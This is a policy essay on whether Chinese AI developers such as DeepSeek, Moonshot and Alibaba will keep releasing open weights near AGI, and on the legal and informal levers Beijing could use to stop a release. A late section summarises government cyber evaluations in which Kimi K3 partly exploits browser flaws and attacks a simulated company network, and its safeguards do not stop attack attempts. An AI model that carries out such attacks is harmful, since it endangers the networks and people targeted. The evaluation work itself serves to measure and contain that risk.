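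Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max even though it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model Moonshot had published twelve days earlier, on at least one important measure. According to Stan, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, and K3.1 Pro scored 67.2. If companies closed their models as soon as they were good enough to sell, Moonshot should have closed its model, because it was already selling K3.1 Pro and in July had more customers for K3 than it could serve.

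How a company reaches its customers seems to explain the openness of its releases better than the quality of its model does. ByteDance has its Doubao app and Alibaba has its cloud, so neither depends on people downloading its best model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have smaller businesses, and open models made them famous. Six companies are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a startup such as DeepSeek would become less open as it builds up its own customers.

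The companies have best kept their narrowest promises. Moonshot gave dates for two releases and Alibaba named a week for one, and all three arrived on time. Such promises are easy to keep because the model already exists and the company has already decided to publish it. They also show very little about decisions the company has not yet had to make. The companies could gradually depart from the broader statements by Liang, Yan and Alibaba for a long time before anyone could say they had broken them.

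The releases so far don't show which reading is right, because the two differ only on what a company would do if it were clearly ahead of all its rivals, and no Chinese developer has been in that position. The closest cases are Speciale, which led in competition mathematics, and Qwen3.8-Max, which led on PaperBench, both by their developers' own measurements. Both companies published the weights, which is modest evidence for the optimistic reading. But a lead on one test is worth far less than a lead in general ability, so it gives a company less reason to keep a model closed. Past releases can't show whether a company near AGI would still gain by publishing its weights.

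The record also contains only models that companies chose to launch. A company could build a much stronger model and use it only for its own research without having to announce it, and its list of open releases would look the same. Alibaba already uses its models to train their successors, and DeepSeek wants each new model to be useful to its own researchers first.

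## Whether a company would have reason to keep its word near AGI

If Beijing doesn't intervene, a company that builds an AI able to do AI research can choose whether to publish the weights. None of the Chinese leaders who favour openness has made a commitment that would leave him worse off if he kept the weights secret. They have offered only forecasts and intentions. Wu forecast that open models would create more value than closed ones, and he could be wrong about that without breaking his word. Liang probably intends to publish even his strongest model, but he could change his mind.

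Liang's intention to keep DeepSeek's models open also depends on a forecast, because his reason is that he sees no benefit in closing them. If a benefit appeared, he could close them without contradicting himself.

### What would bind a company

Software companies have made binding commitments to openness. In 1998 the Norwegian company Trolltech signed an agreement with the volunteers behind KDE, a desktop for Linux built with Trolltech's Qt software. The agreement said that if the company stopped publishing free versions of Qt, a foundation could release the code under a licence that allows almost any use. It has bound every later owner of Qt.

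No Chinese AI developer appears to have done anything similar. A developer could deposit the weights of each new model with an outside body with the right to publish them after a fixed time, write openness into its articles of association, or sign a contract that entitled a large customer to the weights of future models. The licences on existing models don't commit developers to releasing future ones, since each covers one release.

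### Who controls DeepSeek

Without such an arrangement, DeepSeek's openness depends almost entirely on Liang. The robot maker Unitree disclosed DeepSeek's ownership in August 2026 because DeepSeek was buying shares in Unitree's IPO. Liang controlled 99.7% of DeepSeek, 31.0% directly and 68.7% through two partnerships, according to 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026).

Liang kept this control while raising about 50 billion yuan in June. He put in about 20 billion himself, Tencent put in 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL's group put in 5 billion. JD.com, NetEase and four investment firms supplied most of the rest. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who puts the company's value after the round at about 400 billion yuan. At that valuation, the outside investors' 30 billion bought roughly 7.5% of the company.

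Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that the commercial investors got no votes and cannot sell for five years, while the national AI fund invested directly and got votes without the five-year limit on selling. The fund's 980 million yuan would have bought about 0.25% of the company, nearly all of what Liang does not control.

Liang had turned investors away for years because he expected them to interfere with strategy and push for early revenue and a listing, according to 投资界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026). The terms of the June round protect him from such pressure. The investors also knew beforehand that he planned to keep publishing models, so they can hardly object if he does. But they can't make him publish a model, and they have little reason to want him to.

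DeepSeek now spends far more than it earns. In the first seven months of 2026, it spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025, and took in 475 million yuan of revenue, according to figures from The Information cited in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026). In October it completed a second funding round of $15 billion, nearly double its original target, according to *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (TechNode, 2026). The ownership figures from August predate that round.

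DeepSeek may list its shares in Shanghai early in 2027. 黄 expects that Liang's private agreements with investors would then have to become public governance rules, and that shareholders would look at how well he runs the business as well as at technical breakthroughs. He could probably keep control, because Shanghai's STAR Market allows founders to hold shares with extra votes. A listing doesn't necessarily end openness, either. MiniMax published the weights of its M3.1 Flash model in October 2026, nine months after its shares began trading in Hong Kong.

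A listing would even let Liang make a binding promise. China's securities law makes a company or controlling shareholder that breaks a public promise liable for investors' resulting losses. Liang could promise in the prospectus to publish DeepSeek's models. But only investors who lost money could sue, and keeping a very valuable model private would more likely raise the share price.

### The leaders' reasons, once a model can do research

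Liang said in 2024 that openness attracts researchers, but it hasn't been enough to keep some of them. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) names three researchers who left DeepSeek as rivals offered high pay and share options. Luo Fuli, a core contributor to V3, went to Xiaomi; Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, went to ByteDance; and Wang Bingxuan, who helped create DeepSeek's first language model, went to Tencent. Guo joined ByteDance even though it keeps its best models closed.

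A company would also need fewer researchers if a model could do their work. According to The Low Down, Liang told investors that AI already has taste and intuition, which some people argue would keep the best scientists necessary. He said it lacks only the ability to learn continually. Until a model can work alone, DeepSeek's staff of about 300 will have some power over whether the company keeps open-sourcing its models. If many of them joined to share their work, Liang would risk losing them by ending open releases.

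DeepSeek wants developers to try its next model, so it has reason to protect its reputation by not disappointing them over the current one. That reason weakens if Liang comes to believe that the current model can build its successors with little outside help.

The ecosystem argument holds up better. Liang buys Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, according to ChinaTalk. Open models that run on those chips give other companies a reason to buy them too. An AI researcher would still need chips, which DeepSeek does not make, and would still benefit from hearing how a model fails when other people use it, which is Yan's main reason for openness.

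Alibaba's reason for releasing free models is that they bring customers to its cloud. That reason holds only if Alibaba would rather rent out its chips than use them, and a model that can do AI research would make every chip more valuable to Alibaba itself.

Liang's belief that secrecy brings no benefit is the hardest to maintain, because he wants each model to help DeepSeek build the next one before it is useful to anyone else. If a model does this well, keeping it private could let DeepSeek improve faster than its competitors.

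### The case for publishing anyway

Even then, a company with few chips might benefit from publishing for the same reason Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Other hosts would mostly serve customers the company would have had to turn away. DeepSeek could easily be short of chips to serve an AGI. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies.

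Other hosts would also push the price down, but this bothers Liang less than it would most founders because he plans to charge a modest price anyway and expects others to run his models less efficiently. He told investors that in the worst case, where technical progress stopped, selling API access could support a listed company.

Chip supply also limits what a company could do with a secret model. A model doing AI research might propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company could run only as many as it had chips for.

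Liang's view of progress also supports publishing. He expects no critical point on the way to AGI and thinks model companies differ only in time and cost. If he is right, a secret lead would not last, and DeepSeek would give up little more by publishing an AGI than it did by publishing R1.

### A worked example

How much a company gives up by publishing a model depends on what its rivals already have. In an example with invented numbers, a company is twelve months behind the leader, and both progress at the same speed. The company then builds a model that doubles its research speed. If it publishes the model, the leader's speed doubles too. The table shows how far behind the company is a year later, in months of progress at the original speed.

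| The company publishes | Leader has no such model | Leader has no such model, but far more chips | Leader already has a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| After six months | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Never | 0 | 9 | 12 |

In the first column, a company that never publishes makes 24 months' progress while the leader makes 12, so it catches up. If it publishes after six months, it has closed half the gap by then and gains no further on the leader.

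Openness is easiest to justify in the last column, where the leader is already working at double speed and would gain nothing from the company publishing its model. The company might still want to keep the model from its competitors in China. A competitor that started level with the company and had no such model of its own would be twelve months behind after a year of secrecy, but would still be level if the company had published at once.

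The middle column shows the problem with treating scarce chips as a reason to publish. Here the company has so few chips that the model speeds up its research by only a quarter, while the leader could use the same model to double its speed. Keeping the model secret gains the company just three months in a year, but publishing it at once leaves the company 21 months behind. A shortage of chips reduces what a company gains by keeping a model to itself, but it also makes publishing more dangerous if the company cares about winning.

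In the example, the model stays equally good at research all year. The early months of secrecy would be worth more if the model kept improving itself, and less if the leader soon worked out the same method or hired someone who knew it.

Chinese developers are still behind, so an American company will probably have such a model first. In that case Liang would lose nothing to the leader by publishing, and his reasoning would still hold well into the period of automated AI research. If DeepSeek built one first, keeping his promise would mean giving up a valuable lead.

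In the first column, a six-month delay brings half the benefit of permanent secrecy. None of the leaders has promised to publish an AGI by any particular date, so DeepSeek could use a model privately for six months, release it once it had something better, and truthfully say it was still open source. Outsiders could not measure the delay, because they would not know when the model was finished.

### What happened to OpenAI's promise

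OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and whose patents would be "shared with the world". In 2016 it told the US tax authority that sharing research with the public was central to its mission and that it would release its software under open-source licences (Associated Press, *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*). In its certificate of incorporation, it said only that it would seek to open-source technology "when applicable".

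OpenAI's founders privately expected to become less open. Three weeks after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Elon Musk and the other leaders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He worried that an unscrupulous group with enormous amounts of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe AI that improved very quickly. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange years later as evidence that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. In the fuller text quoted by VentureBeat, Sutskever says that sharing everything is right in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Liang also values openness for recruitment, but no email has become public in which he plans to abandon it.

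OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and kept the weights of GPT-3 private in 2020. It published two smaller open-weight models in August 2025, but its flagship models remain closed. OpenAI had also promised to share its patents. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), it instead pledged to use them only defensively, and the pledge covers only people who do nothing to harm the company or its users.

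Musk sued, and his lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk's $38 million in donations had come without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to list its shares.

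If a co-founder who gave $38 million could not get an answer, a developer who built a product on DeepSeek's models would have little hope of getting one. A promise has more force when it is in a signed agreement with a powerful counterparty. OpenAI signed such an agreement when it restructured in October 2025, promising the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises the state's charities, that its non-profit would keep control of the new company. None of Liang, Wu or Yan has signed a promise about openness with anyone of comparable power.

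### What happened to Meta's promise

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, with the weights of the company's largest Llama model. He wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI and gave business reasons. Meta did not sell access to its models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue. AI was also so competitive that releasing one model would give away little advantage. Liang made much the same point about temporary advantages in his interview that month.

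A year later, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter about superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, but said it hoped to open later versions. By December the best American open model came from Amazon.

### How far the comparison carries over

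Meta is the closer parallel to DeepSeek. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, and its advertising business was very profitable, so neither investors nor a shortage of money forced him to change course. Meta also wasn't ahead of its competitors when it closed its flagship model. Liang has even more control over DeepSeek than Zuckerberg has over Meta, but Zuckerberg's example suggests that a founder's control protects openness only until the founder changes his mind.

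OpenAI's history is more relevant to DeepSeek's finances. OpenAI became less open as it needed billions of dollars from outside, and DeepSeek raised more than $22 billion across its June round and the second half of 2026. But Liang supplied a large part of the first round himself, and the commercial investors in that round cannot vote.

DeepSeek also has more to lose by closing its models than either American company did. Llama was a side project for Meta, and OpenAI gained a vast audience through ChatGPT without publishing the model behind it. DeepSeek has put little effort into its consumer products and owes its fame to models that people could download. Foreign businesses that would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers can run those models on their own machines, but they could not do so with a closed flagship model.

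OpenAI and Meta both gradually became less open, citing safety as a reason to be selective about what they published. Neither had to announce that it was breaking a promise. Under DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy, Liang could limit the company's releases in the same way.

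## How the Chinese state could stop a release

Even if a Chinese company decided to publish a very capable model, the state could stop it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that the government can block a release, by legal or other means. The government's most direct legal tool is export control, and since October 2026 companies have had to register some technology exports in advance. Its other powers mostly let it threaten a company's business, funding or staff. Officials have to act before the weights go online, because they cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

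### Export control

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministries can change it quickly. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added recommendation algorithms like the one that chooses TikTok's videos to the list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include the algorithm in a sale.

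On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to those whose export is banned or restricted, in an announcement on the commerce ministry's website (商务部, 2026). The table draws on 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which printed the ministry's explanation, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), which summarised a post about the draft by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

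| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Exports a model trained on "important data", whatever its size | Needs a licence |
| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence as soon as the company reports it |
| Installs a restricted model on other people's computers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
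| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Shares technology that is already public | Not covered |

The post also gives thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, which Chinese companies published in the summer of 2026, both exceed the parameter threshold. The rules would therefore apply to new models of that size, long before anyone claimed to have AGI.

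The ministry evidently regards publishing weights as an export, since it offers a licence for it. As long as the licence is automatic, developers do little more than notify the ministry. To stop a release, the ministry could end automatic licensing for the most capable models and require developers to submit ordinary applications, which officials have up to 30 working days to review and can refuse. A developer could still sell access to the model abroad, so it would have less reason to fight a refusal.

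The draft also bans exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. A model that is very good at programming can probably do this, so officials could apply the ban to a general-purpose model if they interpreted it broadly. In that case, an automatic licence would presumably not help the company.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they export anything on the draft list. Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked about it. If the post is right, DeepSeek now has official permission to publish, and the state could presumably withdraw it.

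The registration form suits a sale better than an open release. It has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export, but model weights posted on Hugging Face have no particular recipient and no price. 华尔街见闻 reports that the ministry also leaves exporters to judge whether they need to register.

Open releases continued under the new requirement. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministries were still collecting comments on the draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives 15 November as the closing date for comments.

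Export control is weakest against a release that officials don't know about in advance, because even weights as large as Qwen3.8-Max's take about half an hour to upload over a 10-gigabit connection. Restricting the download to users in China would hardly help, because any of them could pass the weights on.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, probably does not cover merely publishing a model's weights. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the measures with six other bodies. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, and weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. Article 2 also exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service.

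But most of the companies that publish weights also run services. The regulation covers companies that provide services through an API, and those whose products could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese developers routinely do both before opening a chatbot to the public. If DeepSeek published a model against official wishes, the regulator could threaten to suspend its services.

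Liang might not worry much about losing the chatbot. According to ChinaTalk, he told investors that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025. Losing API sales would hurt DeepSeek more, because business customers are its biggest source of revenue.

The regulator can also order ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, to delete a model. It has no such power over Hugging Face, an American company. China has blocked Hugging Face's website since 2023, but Chinese developers still publish there.

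### Security and data law

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. This definition is so broad that officials who wanted to stop a release could probably find some core data in a very large model's training material. The draft export rules would then ban the model's export. Outsiders could not check the finding, since Chinese developers do not publish their training data. Article 24 of the law also lets the state review any handling of data that might affect national security, and the company cannot appeal the decision.

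Officials could also classify a model, or the methods behind it, as a state secret, which would make publication a crime. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) cites a source who said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. Such a rule would deter employees from posting weights without permission, but it would not obviously apply to a company that chose to publish its own model.

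Officials are not publicly known to have used these laws to stop the release of an AI model. Their treatment of the ride-hailing company Didi suggests what a company might face if it released one without their approval. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Two days later the internet regulator opened a security review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Within about a year Didi had left the New York exchange and the regulator had fined it 8 billion yuan. A similar penalty might deter other AI developers, but it would not remove copies of a model already in circulation.

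### Investment review and the Manus case

The Chinese state's best-documented intervention against an AI company was over the sale of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December.

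On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the order was one line long and did not name Meta. The commission's office for reviewing the security of foreign investment issued it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) traces the office's powers to measures that took effect in 2021. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) called this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

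The order worked even though the deal had little formal connection to China and had been announced four months earlier. The buyer was a Delaware company and a Singapore company operated Manus, according to Chambers, which publishes guides to the legal profession. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the business back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had created since the acquisition, as part of its return to independence.

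Investment review cannot stop a company from publishing weights, because publishing them involves no purchase. But a founder who expected a ban could not rely on avoiding it by moving his company to Singapore and publishing from there, since Manus had moved to Singapore and was still within Beijing's reach. Potkin reports that the authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other AI startups that had gone abroad had broken export-control law.

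The state is also gaining control over who funds AI development. Moonshot and StepFun, a Shanghai startup, reportedly need official approval to accept American investment. In early June 2026 the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology and data, and officials have raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI startups. According to the law firm Withers, the securities regulator is also steering companies away from listing through offshore holding companies and toward selling shares in the mainland company itself, which keeps the listed business under Chinese law.

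A startup that needs new money every few months would find it hard to publish a model after officials asked it not to. This pressure works less well on DeepSeek, whose known investors are Chinese and which has just raised a lot of money, but it still needs the securities regulator's approval to list in Shanghai.

### Pressure without a legal order

Officials can often get a company to comply without a written order. They can summon its leaders to a meeting, a practice called *yuetan* (约谈), and tell them what they expect. They already meet AI companies about sensitive questions, as in the 2026 talks on limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. A private request might leave no public trace. If the company then delayed releasing the weights or published a smaller model, outsiders could take this for a commercial decision. For example, it would be hard to tell from the outside whether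 Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed for commercial reasons or because officials asked it to.

The state can pressure individuals by restricting their travel. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand over their passports. A year later the authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while examining the company's sale to Meta. A travel ban can't stop an employee in China from uploading a model, but it keeps the people responsible in the country, where the police can find them. It also makes it harder for a team to leave and start again abroad.

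The Communist Party's constitution requires any company with at least three party members to set up a party organisation. In a private company this body has no formal power over business decisions, but it can tell officials what the company is planning and tell managers what officials want. That might give the state early warning of a release. Outsiders can't easily judge how much influence party members have inside an AI lab.

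A state shareholder can have formal power even with a tiny stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Small stakes with special rights like this are called golden shares. The national AI fund has a small stake in DeepSeek, but it could use that stake to block Liang from releasing a model only if its contract gave it a veto.

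### The Ant Group precedent

In November 2020 the state stopped Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. Ant, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, was going to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, more than any company had ever raised in a listing. Its controlling shareholder was Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder and probably the best-known businessman in China.

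On 24 October Ma gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two Ant executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, citing the meeting and regulatory changes, and the Hong Kong listing was halted too. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

Officials suspended Ant's IPO ten days after Jack Ma's speech. Moonshot published the weights of its last two flagship models slightly more than ten days after announcing them, so officials could have stopped either release if they had acted as fast as they did with Ant. To stop one of DeepSeek's same-day releases, they would have to know about the model beforehand.

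Ant also needed an exchange's approval, and the date its shares would start trading was public. A company can release a model without an exchange, a bank or any other intermediary in China. If it has registered its technology in advance, officials may know that a release is coming, but not necessarily when.

The greatest difference is that the state could undo Ant's preparations. Investors got their money back, and the company stayed private. After a model's release, Beijing could make Liang delete it from DeepSeek's Hugging Face page and prevent him from publishing updates or the next model, but it could not make strangers abroad delete their copies. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models work only at the right chokepoints.

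### How much freedom private companies have

So far, Chinese AI companies seem to have had considerable freedom to publish. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that the leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models. They had some reason to deny such pressure, since admitting it might make foreign customers wary. But the releases support their account. Webster concludes from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. If so, the companies were free to publish because officials did not object, and that freedom is weak evidence about what would happen if officials did object.

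Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk thought he probably wanted to assure them that he would manage their money soundly. It warned against taking the remark literally, as a claim to independence, because the Communist Party has far more power to coerce DeepSeek than a small lab has to resist. The national AI fund bought its stake in the company the following month.

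Liang was talking about a rescue, so even if his remark is true, it is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek could defy a ban. A company that gets no state support has no subsidy for officials to withdraw, but it still needs licences, a stock exchange and chips. Liang told the same investors that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", presumably ones sold in breach of American export controls. DeepSeek also buys chips from Huawei, and officials could probably obstruct both supplies.

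The state would mostly have to rely on deterrence to stop the release of a finished model, since anyone with access to the weights could put them online in an evening. A founder willing to lose his company, and perhaps his freedom, could still publish. Liang does not seem to want that conflict. According to ChinaTalk, he would rather not be openly part of "China, Inc." but sees value in aligning with Beijing on technological self-sufficiency. If officials asked him to withhold a model, he would probably agree.

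## Whether Beijing would want to stop one

Officials are not known to have stopped any Chinese company from publishing a model. The export rules they proposed in October 2026 would let open releases continue but would make it easier to hold back the most capable models later. Some observers expect officials to keep backing open models, some expect them to end open releases of the most capable ones, and others think officials have not decided.

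### The case for each view

Beijing may want to keep supporting open models because China is short of chips. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open models partly make up for the shortage, because developers around the world improve them and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the published weights. Open models also win China influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries using Chinese open models will also come to accept China's technical standards and rules. The United States can restrict chip exports to China, but Cheung and Wang say it has no legal tool for controlling weights that are already public.

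A ministry, bank or army unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. This is a security argument for giving the weights to Chinese institutions, but a company could do that without releasing them to the public.

Those who expect officials to keep the most capable models closed point out that nobody can recall published weights, and that China could keep most of the benefits of openness by publishing everything less capable. The United States has already restricted its own best models. Potkin reports that in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and that Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws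 by itself.

Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China "may make the same calculation as the US" as its open models approach similar cyber and biological risks (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). The trade publication Compliance Week expects a very capable Chinese model to go first to government agencies and trusted institutions, then to registered users through a monitored API, and later to consumers in a weaker version. It thinks the hardest decision would be whether to release the weights.

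The third view is that officials have good reason to wait. As long as Chinese models trail American ones, any new danger will probably appear in America first, and China can respond by blocking its own companies' next release. If officials stopped open releases of the most capable models now, they would give up the benefits of openness to avoid a danger that might never appear, but they might also regret promising to keep those releases open.

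All three views fit every release to date. They differ on what officials would do about a model more dangerous or more valuable than any a Chinese company has published so far.

### The May roundtable and the July talks

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Potkin, working from a summary in an official court journal, writes that the participants proposed a tiered system. Cheung and Wang attribute the proposal to one of them, Chen Bing of Nankai University:

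- **Basic, general-purpose technology:** developers would file paperwork with a regulator.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers would face export controls and a security assessment.
- **Core technology bearing on national security:** developers would in principle not publish it, or would open it only within a tightly controlled scope.

A scholar's suggestion at a court seminar is not government policy, though the setting makes it look more official. Other Chinese academics have made similar proposals. Huang Li, whose research is supported by a major national fund, wants to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would rule out almost any model that is good at programming.

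By July, officials were discussing limits too. On July 7, Potkin reported that the commerce ministry had met top technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, over the past month to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The state planning agency also attended. Two of her sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect.

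OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a summary of another press report, reports that the ministry had discussed limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while still letting foreign customers use the models as a service.

Officials seem to have had two worries, which could lead to different rules. If they mainly fear misuse, they should restrict models that are good at cyberattacks, even for users in China. If they mainly fear that foreign competitors will benefit from Chinese technology, they should stop offering the best models for download, even harmless ones, but continue selling access to them. The plan to restrict only foreign downloads fits the second worry better, and OODA Loop also reports that the ministry wanted to keep advanced technology and star startups out of Western hands. Potkin's sources described deep concern about Mythos,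 but the fear was that Washington would use it against China, which closing Chinese models would not prevent.

Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference later in July still reported no pressure to close their models. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, offered three possible explanations: the labs did not yet know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The first is unlikely for Alibaba and Z.ai, which had been at the talks. The October draft best fits the third explanation.

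### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Some observers concluded that China had decided in favor of open models whatever the risks.

Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi set out four views on AI, and although openness came first, the second called for awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, when it meant sharing software and technical advances in general.

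Xi's warning about control is just as hard to interpret. Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has pointed out that "control" here means more than preventing an AI from going rogue. Graylin found that Chinese regulators still focus on information security and political content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or AI escaping human control. Officials could therefore cite the speech to justify either a release or a ban, and Xi did not say in it when a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

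Other official actions that year were equally mixed. The planning agency had blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April and attended the talks on restricting foreign access. On the day of Xi's speech, the agency issued an action plan for helping developing countries with AI. FDD, a Washington think tank, had already written that Beijing might be divided between confidence in its open-source labs and concern about their most capable products (FDD 2026).

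### What Kimi K3 could do

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American testing institutes released a joint study of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at such tasks in June.

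ExploitBench tested models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The models had to turn each flaw into a working attack and got partial credit for steps along the way. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

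The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times out of ten.

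The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

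Chinese officials could have read these results, or obtained their own, before the weights came out. They evidently accepted the release of a model that could complete an attack on a simulated company network and would not refuse to try. This does not show that they would accept a model as capable as Mythos, because Kimi K3 was far less capable.

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such models changes little, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with one, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. That argument depends on Chinese models staying behind American ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models in cyberattack ability narrowed during 2026.

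### Webster on what might change officials' minds

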